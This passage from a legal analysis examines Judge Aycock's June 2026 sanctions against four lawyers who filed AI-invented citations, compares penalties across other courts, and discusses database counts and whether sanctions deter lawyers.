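Aycock's finding that Wilson "knew, or reasonably should have known" of the risk combines two states of mind. A lawyer who knows that a tool invents cases and files its output unchecked has disregarded a known danger. If she merely should have known, she was careless, which is normally negligence. Aycock used that word for Ridgeway and McClinton, whom she cleared of bad faith.

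Aycock also wrote that relying on AI output without verifying it was enough on its own to support a finding of bad faith. In an earlier case, she had collected decisions from around the country that treated unverified fake citations as "tantamount to bad faith". The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another such decision, *Heimkes*, in which a lawyer filed several papers with fabricated citations and neither verified nor corrected them. The Fifth Circuit also lets a judge infer bad faith when it is obvious from the record.

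The judge in *Johnson* took this reasoning further than Aycock did. He called Reeves's conduct "recklessness in the extreme" because Reeves had ignored repeated warnings and his firm's rules. He also found that two of Reeves's colleagues, who had not used AI or known that Reeves had, acted in a way tantamount to bad faith because they made no effort to find out whether the motions were true. William Cranford checked Reeves's additions only for grammar and typing errors before signing and filing the motions, and William Lunsford, who led the group, let Cranford add his name.

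Cranford and Lunsford behaved much as Ridgeway and McClinton did. Somewhat more counted against them, because Cranford filed the motions himself, and Lunsford supervised the team and asked to skip the hearing within hours of the judge's order. Even so, the comparison shows how uncertain the boundary between negligence and bad faith is. One federal judge treated signing without checking as tantamount to bad faith, while another in the neighbouring state treated it as mere negligence.

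Furman reached the opposite result in a case with more sympathetic facts. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, wanted an early end to the court supervision that followed his prison sentence. Google Bard, an early chatbot, gave him citations to three cases that did not exist. He sent them to his lawyer, David Schwartz, who used them without looking them up. Schwartz said he thought they came from Danya Perry, an experienced lawyer who had commented on an earlier draft, and Furman believed him. Furman called the mistake "certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but found no bad faith and did not sanction Schwartz.

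*Cohen* helps Wilson less than its result suggests, because Schwartz thought a capable lawyer had found the cases, while Wilson knew that a program had supplied hers. But the decision shows that failing to check, even through extreme carelessness, isn't always bad faith. The Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from the Alabama judge's court, has likewise held that simple recklessness amounts to bad faith only with "something more". In *Johnson*, the warnings that Reeves had ignored were part of what met that requirement.

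Other courts have avoided the problem by using rules that do not depend on bad faith. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, the federal appeals courts for the Sixth and Seventh Circuits both acted against lawyers in 2026 without requiring bad faith. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* explains that the Tenth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer, Amarsingh, under an appeals rule that sets an objective standard for conduct. Small (2026) reported in *AZ Court of Appeals* that an Arizona appeals court also held that courts can punish unintentional false citations. These decisions support punishing carelessness, but they do not establish that carelessness is bad faith.

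On this evidence, the finding against Williams is sound. She knew that she had to verify the software's output and did not do it. The finding against Wilson is easier to challenge. Aycock said she did not believe Wilson's claim of ignorance, which a judge who has questioned a witness in person is entitled to do. If she meant that Wilson actually knew of the risk, the finding can stand. But the words "or reasonably should have known" make it unclear whether she meant this, because they would also cover a lawyer who was truthful about not knowing.

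The difference could matter on appeal. Wilson's breach of Rule 11 and her fine do not depend on bad faith, because the rule allows a judge to order a penalty payable to the court. Her two-year bar is more vulnerable. Aycock could have protected it by finding plainly that Wilson knew, and explaining the basis for that finding. It would have helped to know whether Wilson had ever looked up a citation from First Drafts during her months of using it and failed to find it.

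### What to do on discovering a false citation

A lawyer who finds a false citation in a filed brief can still limit the damage. The steps below are based on what judges praised and criticised in these cases.

1. Confirm the error and save the evidence. The lawyer should look up the citation in a proper database and keep the drafts, the instructions given to the AI tool and its output. Everyone else who signed the brief needs to know straight away.

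2. Tell the court and the other side at once. Elrod wrote that if Hersh had noticed the errors before the judges did, she should have alerted them immediately and asked to file a correct brief. The first notice can be short. It should identify the false citation and withdraw it, without waiting for a full review.

3. Tell the client. Lunsford promptly informed the prison department and the state attorney general's office when the judge in *Johnson* issued the order to show cause. Butler Snow also promised not to charge the state for dealing with the errors.

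4. Check everything else. Butler Snow paid another law firm to review its team's filings in Alabama's federal courts and the Eleventh Circuit back to April 2023. The results helped to persuade the judge not to suspend the three lawyers. Someone who practises alone can at least check every filing in the case and then any others prepared with the same tool. The person who drafted the brief should lead this work.

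5. Ask permission to file a corrected brief. It should contain authorities that the lawyer has read, and drop any argument that no longer has support. In a bankruptcy case described in Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025), the judge publicly reprimanded a lawyer who had "doubled down, tripled down, and quadrupled down" on arguments that her citations did not support.

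6. Give the full explanation the first time. It should name the tool, say what it was for and admit which checks the lawyer skipped. A federal judge in Louisiana fined one lawyer $1,000 after taking account of his "candor and sincerity", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Mealey's' *Attempts To Hide AI Use Show Bad Faith* (2026) reports that a California judge found bad faith partly because a lawyer had tried to bury his use of AI. Lawyers should write this explanation themselves.

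7. Attend any hearing in person unless the judge agrees otherwise, and make sure that any reason for asking to be excused is true on the day.

8. Change the way of working before filing anything else, in any court. If the lawyer keeps using AI to draft, someone must look up every citation before the next brief goes out.

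## Choosing the sanctions and dealing with clients left without lawyers

On 8 June 2026, Aycock fined the four lawyers a total of $8,000, removed them all from the case and barred the two drafting lawyers from her district for two years. The table is based on the sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi.

| Lawyer | Client | Fine | Position in this case | Further penalties |
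|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kathryn Williams | City | $3,500 | *Pro hac vice* admission revoked | Two-year bar from the Northern District of Mississippi |
| Kathleen Wilson | Withers | $2,500 | *Pro hac vice* admission revoked | Two-year bar from the district, and a course on AI and legal ethics |
| Shauncey Ridgeway | Withers | $1,000 | Removed | None |
| Mark McClinton | City | $1,000 | Removed | None |

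The lawyers had 30 days to pay the fines, which go to the court. Aycock also referred all four for disciplinary proceedings and had copies of her order sent to the state bars of Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. These proceedings can end with a lawyer losing their licence, but a referral does not guarantee any action. In *Federal judge removes attorneys from Mississippi case for irresponsible AI use* (Bose, 2026), University of Mississippi law professor Ben Cooper said the bars would have to decide whether to prosecute, and the lawyers could then defend themselves.

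The ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* swapped the two larger fines, giving $3,500 for Wilson and $2,500 for Williams. Law360 made the same mistake a day after the ruling. Aycock stated the amounts twice in her order, both times with the larger fine for Williams.

### How Aycock decided what was enough

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what will deter the lawyer from repeating the conduct and others in a similar position from copying it. Since 1988, the Fifth Circuit has told judges to choose the least severe sanction that will do this. Judges still have some latitude, because they can consider what it would take to deter other lawyers. A reprimand might have been enough to stop McClinton from lending out his signature, but Aycock also wanted to deter "members of the larger bar". She wrote that no lesser sanction would work, but didn't say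 which ones she had considered.

Aycock listed eight factors that a judge may weigh under Rule 11. They come from a 2018 federal decision in Texas and go back to the official notes on the 1993 version of the rule. She did not work through them one at a time, but most of her findings fit under at least one.

| Factor | What Aycock found |
|---|---|
| Was the conduct wilful or negligent? | Bad faith by Wilson and Williams, negligence by Ridgeway and McClinton |
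| Was it isolated or part of a pattern? | A pattern for Wilson (several filings) and for Williams (two briefs) |
| Did it affect one event or the whole case? | She could not decide the request for summary judgment, so the case could not move forward |
| Had the lawyer done something similar before? | No court had sanctioned Wilson for misusing AI by the January hearing |
| Did the lawyer intend to cause injury? | No finding |
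| What did it cost in time and expense? | A stalled case, but no estimate in hours or dollars |
| Did the person have legal training? | Yes, all four |
| What will deter others, given the person's means? | Fines combined with other penalties, but no discussion of anyone's finances |

Aycock also considered whether each lawyer had been candid, accepted responsibility and tried to repair the damage. These factors helped Ridgeway and McClinton most, since both had admitted their failures and reported themselves to the bar. Wilson and Williams had been open about using AI, but she decided that other facts outweighed this.

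Aycock said she did not consider Wilson's later filings in Louisiana or Williams's untrue scheduling claim when choosing the sanctions, so neither should have added to the fines. But the order describes both at length, and Aycock sent copies to the judges in the Louisiana and New Jersey cases involved. The bars will read about them too, so either could still lead to discipline.

Aycock may not have kept Wilson's later filings entirely separate, because a judge who has decided that an apology was insincere will probably give it less weight. But Wilson's pattern of errors in this case and Aycock's finding that Wilson knew the risk are enough to explain the penalty.

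### Why Williams paid more than Wilson

Aycock did not explain the $1,000 difference. The most likely reason is what Williams already knew from her firm's policy and her courses on AI. Aycock called it "particularly egregious" that a partner had ignored her own firm's policy. Wilson had no such policy and had taken no course on AI, so Aycock ordered only her to take one.

Williams had also tried to play down the violation by stressing that her statements of law were correct. Her briefs contained four invented cases and Wilson's contained two, but Aycock did not compare the numbers.

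Wilson's errors, however, affected more filings, and Aycock gave her almost no credit for correcting them, while acknowledging that Williams had sought to file corrected briefs. Aycock also counted the stalled summary judgment motion against Wilson, but not expressly against Williams, whose brief had cited *Miller v. City of Greenville* in support of the same motion.

Wilson's errors were therefore more extensive, but Williams acted with greater knowledge. Williams's larger fine makes sense if Aycock gave knowledge more weight, which is defensible because deliberately ignoring a safeguard is worse than not having one. That choice means a written policy can increase a lawyer's penalty. But a firm would be wrong to conclude that it was safer without one, because Wilson had none and was still found to have acted in bad faith and barred for two years.

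### Two earlier orders from the same judge

Aycock had sanctioned lawyers in two other cases on 19 December 2025, a month before the Aberdeen lawyers appeared in front of her.

One was *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, an age discrimination case. *Lazy and Sanctioned* (2025), a blog post about the order, says that an associate named Jane Watson had used the chatbot Grok to research and draft a brief. The brief cited one case that did not exist and misrepresented several real ones. An opposing lawyer in another case had found similar errors in her work in March 2025. Her firm's three lawyers then took a course on AI ethics, and the firm limited its staff to the AI tools in its case-management software. Aycock found that Watson had consistently broken this policy since then. When the firm reviewed its filings, it found ten cases with unverified or inaccurate citations.

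Aycock did not fine anyone in *Billups*. The lawyers had already taken training, reported themselves to the bar and told their client, and Aycock concluded that a fine would not have "a meaningful deterrent effect". She removed Jane Watson and the firm's two partners, Nick Norris and Louis Watson, from the case. All three had to send the order to the judge in every case they had pending, audit every substantive filing that Jane Watson had signed as an associate, and swear to the results. Jane Watson also had to withdraw from her other cases before Aycock and stay out of the judge's courtroom for two years.

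In the other case, Disability Rights Mississippi, an advocacy group, sued for access to the Palmer Home for Children. *The $20,000 Hallucination* (2025), on the blog Jackson Jambalaya, quotes much of that order. The group's litigation director, Greta Kemp Martin, had put three false cases and six false quotations into three filings. A week after Palmer Home's lawyers reported the problem, she filed a response that repeated one of the quotations.

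Martin denied using AI. She said the errors came from a private document in which she kept citations next to her own summaries, and that she had pasted the summaries into her briefs as quotations. She could not produce the original version, because she had revised it after the order to show cause. Aycock was highly suspicious that Martin had used an AI tool, as Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) also reported. Aycock found bad faith regardless of whether Martin had used one, concluding that Martin had deliberately misled her by claiming that the false quotations did not change what the cases had held.

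Palmer Home had asked for $27,252 for its lawyers' extra work, and Aycock ordered Martin to pay $20,883 of it. Martin also had to take a three-hour course, and Aycock reported her to the state bar. Palmer Home's lawyers were from Butler Snow. Five months earlier, an Alabama judge had removed three of the firm's lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn*. That judge decided the case called for "more than a fine and reprimand", according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025).

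Martin's bill was about six times Williams's fine, but it was to reimburse an opponent who had spent money exposing her errors. In Aberdeen, both sides had filed false citations and neither had exposed the other's, so neither had an obvious claim to be repaid.

The *Billups* order is harder to reconcile with *Withers*. Ridgeway and McClinton had also reported themselves to the bar and their clients knew about the problem, yet Aycock fined each lawyer $1,000. She did not explain why fines would deter lawyers in one case and not in the other. She may have thought the audits and letters to other judges in *Billups* were a heavier burden than any fine, and the Aberdeen lawyers did not have to do either.

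### Six months' suspension in the Ninth Circuit

Five days before Aycock's order, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, punished two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). The brief cited two cases that did not exist, *Eduardo v. Garland* and *Lay v. Holder*, and attributed words to two real decisions that do not contain them.

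Rounds noticed the invented cases while preparing for oral argument, and Sethi asked to correct them as "typographical errors", offering *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder* in their place. These are real cases with similar names, but they have different volume and page numbers and do not support the points in the brief. The judges concluded that the lawyers had looked for the real cases with the closest names in order to hide where the invented ones had come from.

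At the argument Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI. A few minutes later, under further questioning, he said it was possible. A law graduate without a licence had written the brief, and no licensed lawyer at the firm had read the cases it cited. In their written response Sethi and Rounds accepted that AI was probably the source, but maintained that they had honestly believed the false citations were typing errors. They pointed to a firm policy against AI, which the judges called irrelevant. Sethi also corrected invented citations in another case without saying that the cited cases did not exist.

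The judges fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practice before the Ninth Circuit for six months. Sethi and Rounds had to send the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must attach to each court filing a sworn statement that says whether AI was used to prepare the filing, names any tool used and confirms that the citations are real.

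In Aberdeen, the lawyers who wrote the briefs were punished more severely than those who only signed them. The Ninth Circuit gave Rounds and Sethi the same penalty, although only Sethi's name was on the briefs, because it was mainly punishing what both men had said afterwards. The judges wrote that they might have imposed a lighter penalty if the two had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they first asked to correct the brief.

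### Were like cases treated alike?

Some judges have been much more lenient. In August 2025 a Louisiana lawyer, David Pellegrin, admitted drafting a brief with Google Gemini without verifying its sources, although he knew such tools could invent material. According to Ropes & Gray, the judge in *Lee v. R&R Home Care, Inc* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, considered his remorse and his efforts to educate himself, and fined him $1,000, which he had to pay himself.

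In March 2026, two lawyers in *Moulder v. Davis School District* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the District of Utah, had to explain two non-existent cases and one non-existent quotation. *Civil Rights Attys Sanctioned After Admitting AI Errors* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge ordered ethics training but no additional fee sanctions, because the lawyers had "sincerely" accepted responsibility.

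Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a severe example, in which an Illinois state court fined a law firm $50,000 and its lawyer $10,000 in December 2025. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog reports that the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* for more than 24 fake citations and for misrepresenting the lower court's sanctions order.

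In August 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi chose not to add to earlier penalties. Law360's *Miss. Judge Declines New Sanctions Over AI Citations* says the Northern District's 2025 sanctions were enough to cover separate AI errors made at about the same time in the state's Southern District. That is sensible, because a lawyer cannot have ignored a punishment that had not yet happened. Wilson could not have made this argument about her errors in Louisiana, because she filed them after Aycock had questioned her in person.

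| Case | Penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Lee*, Louisiana, August 2025 | $1,000 fine | Unverified AI citations, with credit for remorse |
| *Palmer Home*, Aycock, December 2025 | $20,883 to the opponent, a course and a report to the bar | Deliberately misleading the judge |
| *Billups*, Aycock, December 2025 | Three lawyers removed, an audit, and a two-year bar from Aycock's cases for one of them | Repeated errors after warnings and training |
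| Illinois state court, December 2025 | $50,000 for the firm and $10,000 for the lawyer | False citations and quotations |
| *Moulder*, Utah, March 2026 | Ethics training | Errors sincerely admitted |
| *LNU v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each, six-month suspension and two years of sworn statements | Repeated lack of candour |
| *Withers*, Aycock, June 2026 | $1,000 to $3,500 each, four lawyers removed and two barred for two years | Bad faith by the drafting lawyers, carelessness by local counsel |
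| Mississippi, August 2026 | Nothing further | Earlier sanctions were enough |

The law firm Steptoe sees *Withers* and *LNU* as part of a move from modest fines to "sanctions that actually sting". The table gives some support for this if the sting comes from removals and suspensions, but the fines have not obviously grown. The federal judges in the table fined individual lawyers between $1,000 and $3,500 in both 2025 and 2026, and the Fifth Circuit settled on $2,500 in *Fletcher*. Judges were also already using the harsher penalties in 2025, when lawyers were removed in both *Johnson* and *Billups*. The table covers only eight cases, which is far too few to establish a trend.

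Aycock was consistent within *Withers*, giving the two drafting lawyers nearly the same penalty and the two local lawyers exactly the same one, but penalties varied widely between courts. The Utah lawyers and Wilson each had to answer for two invented cases in a brief, and all of them accepted responsibility. The Utah lawyers received training, while Wilson was fined, removed and barred for two years. Wilson's errors in other filings and Aycock's disbelief of her account explain some of this difference.

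Wilson's penalty is harder to reconcile with Pellegrin's. He admitted knowing that AI could invent material and paid $1,000. She paid $2,500, partly because she denied knowing this. She deserved the heavier penalty if she was lying, but if she was telling the truth, she was less to blame than he was.

The two-year bars also seem inconsistent with Aycock's earlier orders. Jane Watson had ignored a warning, a course and a policy, but her bar covered only Aycock's cases. Wilson and Williams are barred from appearing before any judge in the district, although no court had sanctioned them for AI misuse before the hearing. In *Palmer Home*, Aycock found that Martin had deliberately misled her but, as far as the published accounts show, did not impose a bar.

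Their legal positions differed, however. Wilson and Williams were visitors who needed the court's permission to appear, and Aycock stressed that this permission is "a privilege, not a right". Watson was a Mississippi lawyer at the start of her career, and two years without cases before one local judge could mean a good deal less work for her. Williams had never had another case in the state, so the referral to the Texas bar may matter more to Williams than the ban in northern Mississippi.

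Judges in the Fifth Circuit have no agreed scale for these penalties. Aycock noted the lack of a uniform framework for AI cases, and *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), from another trial court in the circuit, says that the standards for sanctions are the same whether or not a lawyer used AI. Those standards give each judge wide discretion. A scale would make outcomes more predictable, but it would have to account for conduct as different as Pellegrin's prompt admission and Rounds's three denials.

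### Sixty days to find a lawyer

Both clients had 60 days, until 7 August 2026, to have new lawyers appear. Aycock said she would dismiss the case without further notice unless by then Withers had a new lawyer appear or told the court in writing that he would represent himself.

Dismissal could have ended Withers's $850,000 claim. Under the federal rules, a dismissal for disobeying a court order normally counts as a decision on the merits, which prevents the plaintiff from suing again, unless the judge says otherwise. Even if Aycock had allowed a new suit, the deadline for filing it might have passed, because the City had refused to pay in 2019.

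The City could not represent itself because organisations, unlike individuals, must appear in federal court through a licensed lawyer. The US Supreme Court noted in 1993 that this had been the rule for corporations for most of two centuries, and it also applies to cities.

Aycock did not say what would happen if the City missed the deadline. She had relieved the City of a default in 2025 and could presumably have let Withers seek another. The threat of dismissal applied only to Withers, since a defendant has no claim to lose and would normally welcome a dismissal.

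Withers was better placed than most people to carry on alone, because he is a lawyer and needs no *pro hac vice* admission to argue his own case. But he would probably also be his own main witness, since the dispute is about work that he says he did.

### Whether the hardship should yield

Aycock acknowledged that removing the lawyers could cause hardship for their clients. Quoting her own order in *Billups*, she wrote that any "minor hardship" must "yield to the seriousness of the misconduct here". She said nothing else about the clients' interests.

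There is a respectable argument for Aycock's decision. A judge has to be able to trust what lawyers tell her, and a fine leaves the same people filing papers in the same case. Clients choose their lawyers, and the law usually holds them to what those lawyers do. In 1962 the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a man's injury claim after his lawyer failed to attend a conference. Aycock was much gentler. She preserved both sides' claims and gave them time. Removing both sides' lawyers also meant that neither side gained an advantage.

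But the hardship may not have been minor. Withers had sued in October 2023, and his trial was two months away when Aycock cancelled it. By the August deadline his case had been on hold for more than six months. Both clients had already paid or owed money for briefs that were useless to the court. Rob Freund, a lawyer quoted by 404 Media, said they were in effect paying for an AI model "to argue against itself". The new lawyers on both sides would have to learn a file almost three years old, and the clients would normally pay for that time. The court had still not decided the City's request for summary judgment or the amount its former lawyers owed Withers for the default.

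The case for removing Wilson and Williams is strong because Aycock found that both acted in bad faith, but it is weaker for local counsel, who were only careless. Ridgeway also knew the record well after her audit. Aycock could have fined her and let her stay until Withers found a new lead lawyer, and done the same with McClinton so that neither side had an advantage. In the Wyoming case against Walmart, Judge Rankin fined local counsel $1,000 for similar carelessness without removing her.

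Neither Withers nor the City seems to have had a say. The client in *Billups* had chosen to stay with Norris after his lawyers' firm broke up in November 2025, but Aycock removed Norris anyway. There are good reasons not to leave this decision to clients, who may not be able to judge whether a lawyer has become reliable. But a client who knows what went wrong and still wants to keep the lawyer has at least some claim to an explanation of why a lesser penalty would not be enough.

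In *LNU*, the Ninth Circuit kept the clients' case separate from the lawyers' misconduct. The judges decided an asylum-seeking family's petition in the family's favour in November 2025 and punished the lawyers seven months later. This was easier for appeal judges, who could read the record and the real law for themselves, than for Aycock, who had a trial to prepare and was relying on both sides' briefs. The Ninth Circuit has not always spared clients, however. In 2024 it struck out a brief made up almost entirely of false or inaccurate citations and dismissed the appeal.

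### Making the former lawyers pay

None of the $8,000 in fines goes to Withers or the City. Because neither side had asked for sanctions, Aycock could not use Rule 11 to award them money. She had found bad faith, so she could probably have used her inherent power to make Wilson and Williams help pay for the new lawyers who would replace them, much as she had made the City's lawyers pay for the default.

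Clients can also pursue their former lawyers themselves. The simplest step is to refuse to pay the fees for the defective briefs, or to ask for a refund. Firms sometimes pay without waiting for an order. In the bankruptcy case that led to a public reprimand for a former Gordon Rees lawyer, the firm paid more than $55,000 towards the legal fees of a hospital and its lender days before the hearing, Bloomberg Government reported. That money covered other parties' costs, but a firm could also reimburse its own client.

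A client can also sue for malpractice, and generally has to prove that the lawyer was careless and that the carelessness caused a loss. Aycock's order would help prove carelessness, since all four lawyers admitted that they had not checked the cases. The loss is harder to prove. A client who says that bad briefs lost him the case usually has to show that he would have won with good ones, and no court has yet decided who should win this case. The cost of hiring new lawyers is easier to measure.

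Withers and the City would also have to weigh the expense of a second lawsuit against a claim that might be modest. The deadline for filing one varies by state and can be as short as a year. A complaint to the bar costs little, but it mainly serves to discipline the lawyer and may bring the client no money.

### The case after June 2026

It is not publicly clear whether new lawyers appeared by 7 August or whether the case is still pending. A web search found no later docket entries, but that is weak evidence that nothing happened, because many entries never appear outside PACER. Law360 wrote in June that Withers "represents himself", but the article appeared a day after Aycock ordered the clerk to take all four lawyers off the docket, so it does not show that Withers had chosen to continue without a lawyer.

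It is also unclear whether any of the lawyers has appealed. They may have to wait until the case ends, because the US Supreme Court held in 1985 that a lawyer's removal from a civil case ordinarily cannot be appealed before then. In 1999 it ruled the same way on a financial penalty for misconduct during the exchange of evidence, even though the lawyer had already left the case. An appeal court might treat the two-year bars differently because they apply beyond this dispute. If it did not, much of Wilson's bar could run before any court reviewed the finding of bad faith behind it.

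Wilson told Bose that the sanctions were fair. She also told the Mississippi Free Press that she expected the bars in Louisiana and Mississippi to review her conduct, and that "they have to do what they have to do". Whether any of the three bars has acted is unknown. Bar investigations are usually confidential in their early stages, so one could already be under way.

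## Whether punishing lawyers reduces false citations, and what else courts have tried

Aycock meant her sanctions to deter other lawyers as well as the four in front of her. Judges had been trying to do this since June 2023, when Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*.

The lawyers were fighting an airline's request to dismiss their client's injury claim. They said their research subscription gave them little access to federal decisions, so they used ChatGPT, which invented at least six. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers stood by the cases even after the airline and Judge Castel had questioned them. Castel found bad faith largely because of this. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

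The story was reported around the world, and some people expected the publicity to solve the problem. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison hoped it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against making the same mistake, but two years later he considered that hope naive (Willison, 2025).

### From one famous case to 2,334

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 and added earlier decisions to it, including a few from before *Mata*. The table shows how the worldwide total has grown. The first two figures come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* and MPR News (2025), and the latest comes from Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

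| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 |
| 10 July 2025 | 206 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 719 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The Decoder wrongly attributed all 129 of the early cases to lawyers, and people still make the same mistake about the total. Vaquill AI sorted the 1,492 American entries in October 2026 by who had used the false material. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). About 20 entries fell in neither group, including some for judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses.

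In *Fletcher*, Elrod counted 239 cases by American lawyers on 18 February 2026. Less than eight months later, Vaquill AI counted 587, almost two and a half times as many, although the two counts may use slightly different definitions. Vaquill AI found four cases decided in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

Elrod wrote in February that the problem was "getting worse—not better", but the quarterly figures since then suggest otherwise. According to Robert, the database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November.

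The number of cases fell by about 19% between the first and third quarters. The fourth-quarter count is much lower still, but it is too early to rely on it because Charlotin often finds decisions some time after judges issue them. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 cases recorded for the whole quarter so far, so some of the additions were probably older decisions. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

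### What gets into the database

Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An accusation from the opposing side is not enough. As an exception, he includes some judges' rulings that people suspect contain AI errors, which he calls a judgement call.

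An entry does not have to involve a punishment. Vaquill AI found that 116 of the 587 entries for American lawyers recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The rest include warnings and orders to show cause. Other trackers use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a British tracker that reached 100 cases in October, counting both suspected and confirmed ones.

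The database omits any false citation that no court wrote about. Some go unnoticed. Others are caught early, and the lawyer withdraws the brief before a judge has to rule on it. Rule 11 encourages this by giving lawyers 21 days to withdraw a challenged paper. Charlotin told MPR News in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found.

The count also depends on Charlotin's ability to keep up the database. In Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, he said the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much". He has a commercial interest in the subject because he sells a citation checker that he developed from the database, but he has not used the figures to exaggerate the problem. He told Robert that, all things considered, he did not think there were that many cases.

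### Why the count cannot settle whether sanctions work

The number of known cases in a given period is roughly the product of three quantities:

known cases = *F* × *e* × *d*

Here *F* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *e* is the share of those filings that still contain a false citation when they reach the court, and *d* is the share of those errors that a court notices and writes about. Sanctions are supposed to reduce *e* by frightening lawyers into checking their citations. Even if sanctions cut *e* in half, the number of known cases would still triple if *F* tripled and *d* doubled.

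Both of the other quantities have probably risen since 2023. Lawyers use AI far more, and judges who have read about *Mata* are more likely to search for an unfamiliar case. The number of cases involving American lawyers could therefore have risen from four to 361 whether sanctions failed completely or worked quite well.

The recent fall is also hard to interpret. Charlotin attributes it mainly to better AI models and tools, which would reduce *e* even if lawyers checked no more carefully. That is plausible, although newer models were not always more accurate in the test by Liu and colleagues. Courts may also be writing fewer decisions about these errors because the errors no longer surprise them.

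Timing is another difficulty, because a decision in the database can come six months or more after the lawyer's conduct, as it did in Aberdeen. Aycock's June order cannot have contributed much to a decline that had already begun in the second quarter.

### How many lawyers use AI

Estimating an error rate requires knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and how many of those had no errors. Nobody has counted either, and surveys give only a rough idea of how many people use the tools.

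Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a 2026 industry report by the software company 8am, in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools at work. She also cites a Law360 Pulse survey of summer associates, the law students whom firms hire for the summer. The share who said they used AI at work rose from 80% in 2025 to 96% in 2026.

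The United States has roughly 1.3 million lawyers. If half of them use AI, the 361 cases involving lawyers from 2026 come to about one for every 1,800 users. This figure gives only a sense of scale, because many lawyers never file anything in court and some may use AI only for tasks such as summarising emails. The rate must be higher among lawyers who rely on AI for their citations, and counting unnoticed errors would raise it further.

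In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, instead compares about 955 documented incidents with some 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of one in 42,000. This makes the problem look smaller than it is, because most of those cases probably never involved a legal brief, let alone one written with AI.

These figures support Charlotin's view that courts catch very few of the lawyers who use AI, but they cannot show whether that is because few lawyers file false citations or because courts miss most of them. The difference matters because criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the size of the penalty. If the same is true of lawyers, a severe order like Aycock's will do little to deter them as long as most false citations go unnoticed.

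### Lawyers who did it again

No published study appears to have tested whether sanctions deter lawyers from filing false citations, or measured how often sanctioned lawyers reoffend. The only evidence is individual cases, and several are discouraging. Wilson's filings in *In re Wise*, made two months after she apologised to Aycock, are one example.

In another case, from Alabama, a lawyer learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to repeat the mistake, and then cited more cases that did not exist. The state's Supreme Court sanctioned him in April 2026, as Melendez (2026) reports in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. In a New York appeal, *LeTennier*, a lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that he added many of them after he had been alerted to the problem. He told the judges that 90% of his citations were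 accurate.

In both of these cases, the lawyer carried on after a warning, before any court had imposed a sanction for the earlier error. They therefore show that a warning can fail, but not that a punishment can. They also can't be used to estimate how often sanctioned lawyers reoffend, because a lawyer who checks every citation after being sanctioned doesn't appear in the news again.

Researchers could properly test whether sanctions reduce false citations by drawing a random sample of briefs from a court's records, looking up every citation, and comparing the error rate before and after a well-known sanction. Such a sample would also catch errors that no judge had noticed. The Northern District of Mississippi would be a good place to try this, because Aycock issued two strongly worded orders there on 19 December 2025 and a third in June 2026, and neighbouring courts could serve as a comparison.

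Riana Pfefferkorn, who studied the lawyers in Charlotin's database, told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get the profession's attention. Such a fine might deter a lawyer who knows the risk and takes it to save an hour, but it is less likely to deter one who trusts the software, because she doesn't expect to be punished. Awarding fees to opponents who expose false citations may be more useful, since it gives those opponents a reason to check.

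Courts also enforce the rules too unevenly to send lawyers a clear message. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy appeal in which Judge Hamilton found "an astonishing number" of wrong or hallucinated citations in one brief. He wanted to impose sanctions, as the court had in other recent cases, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care.

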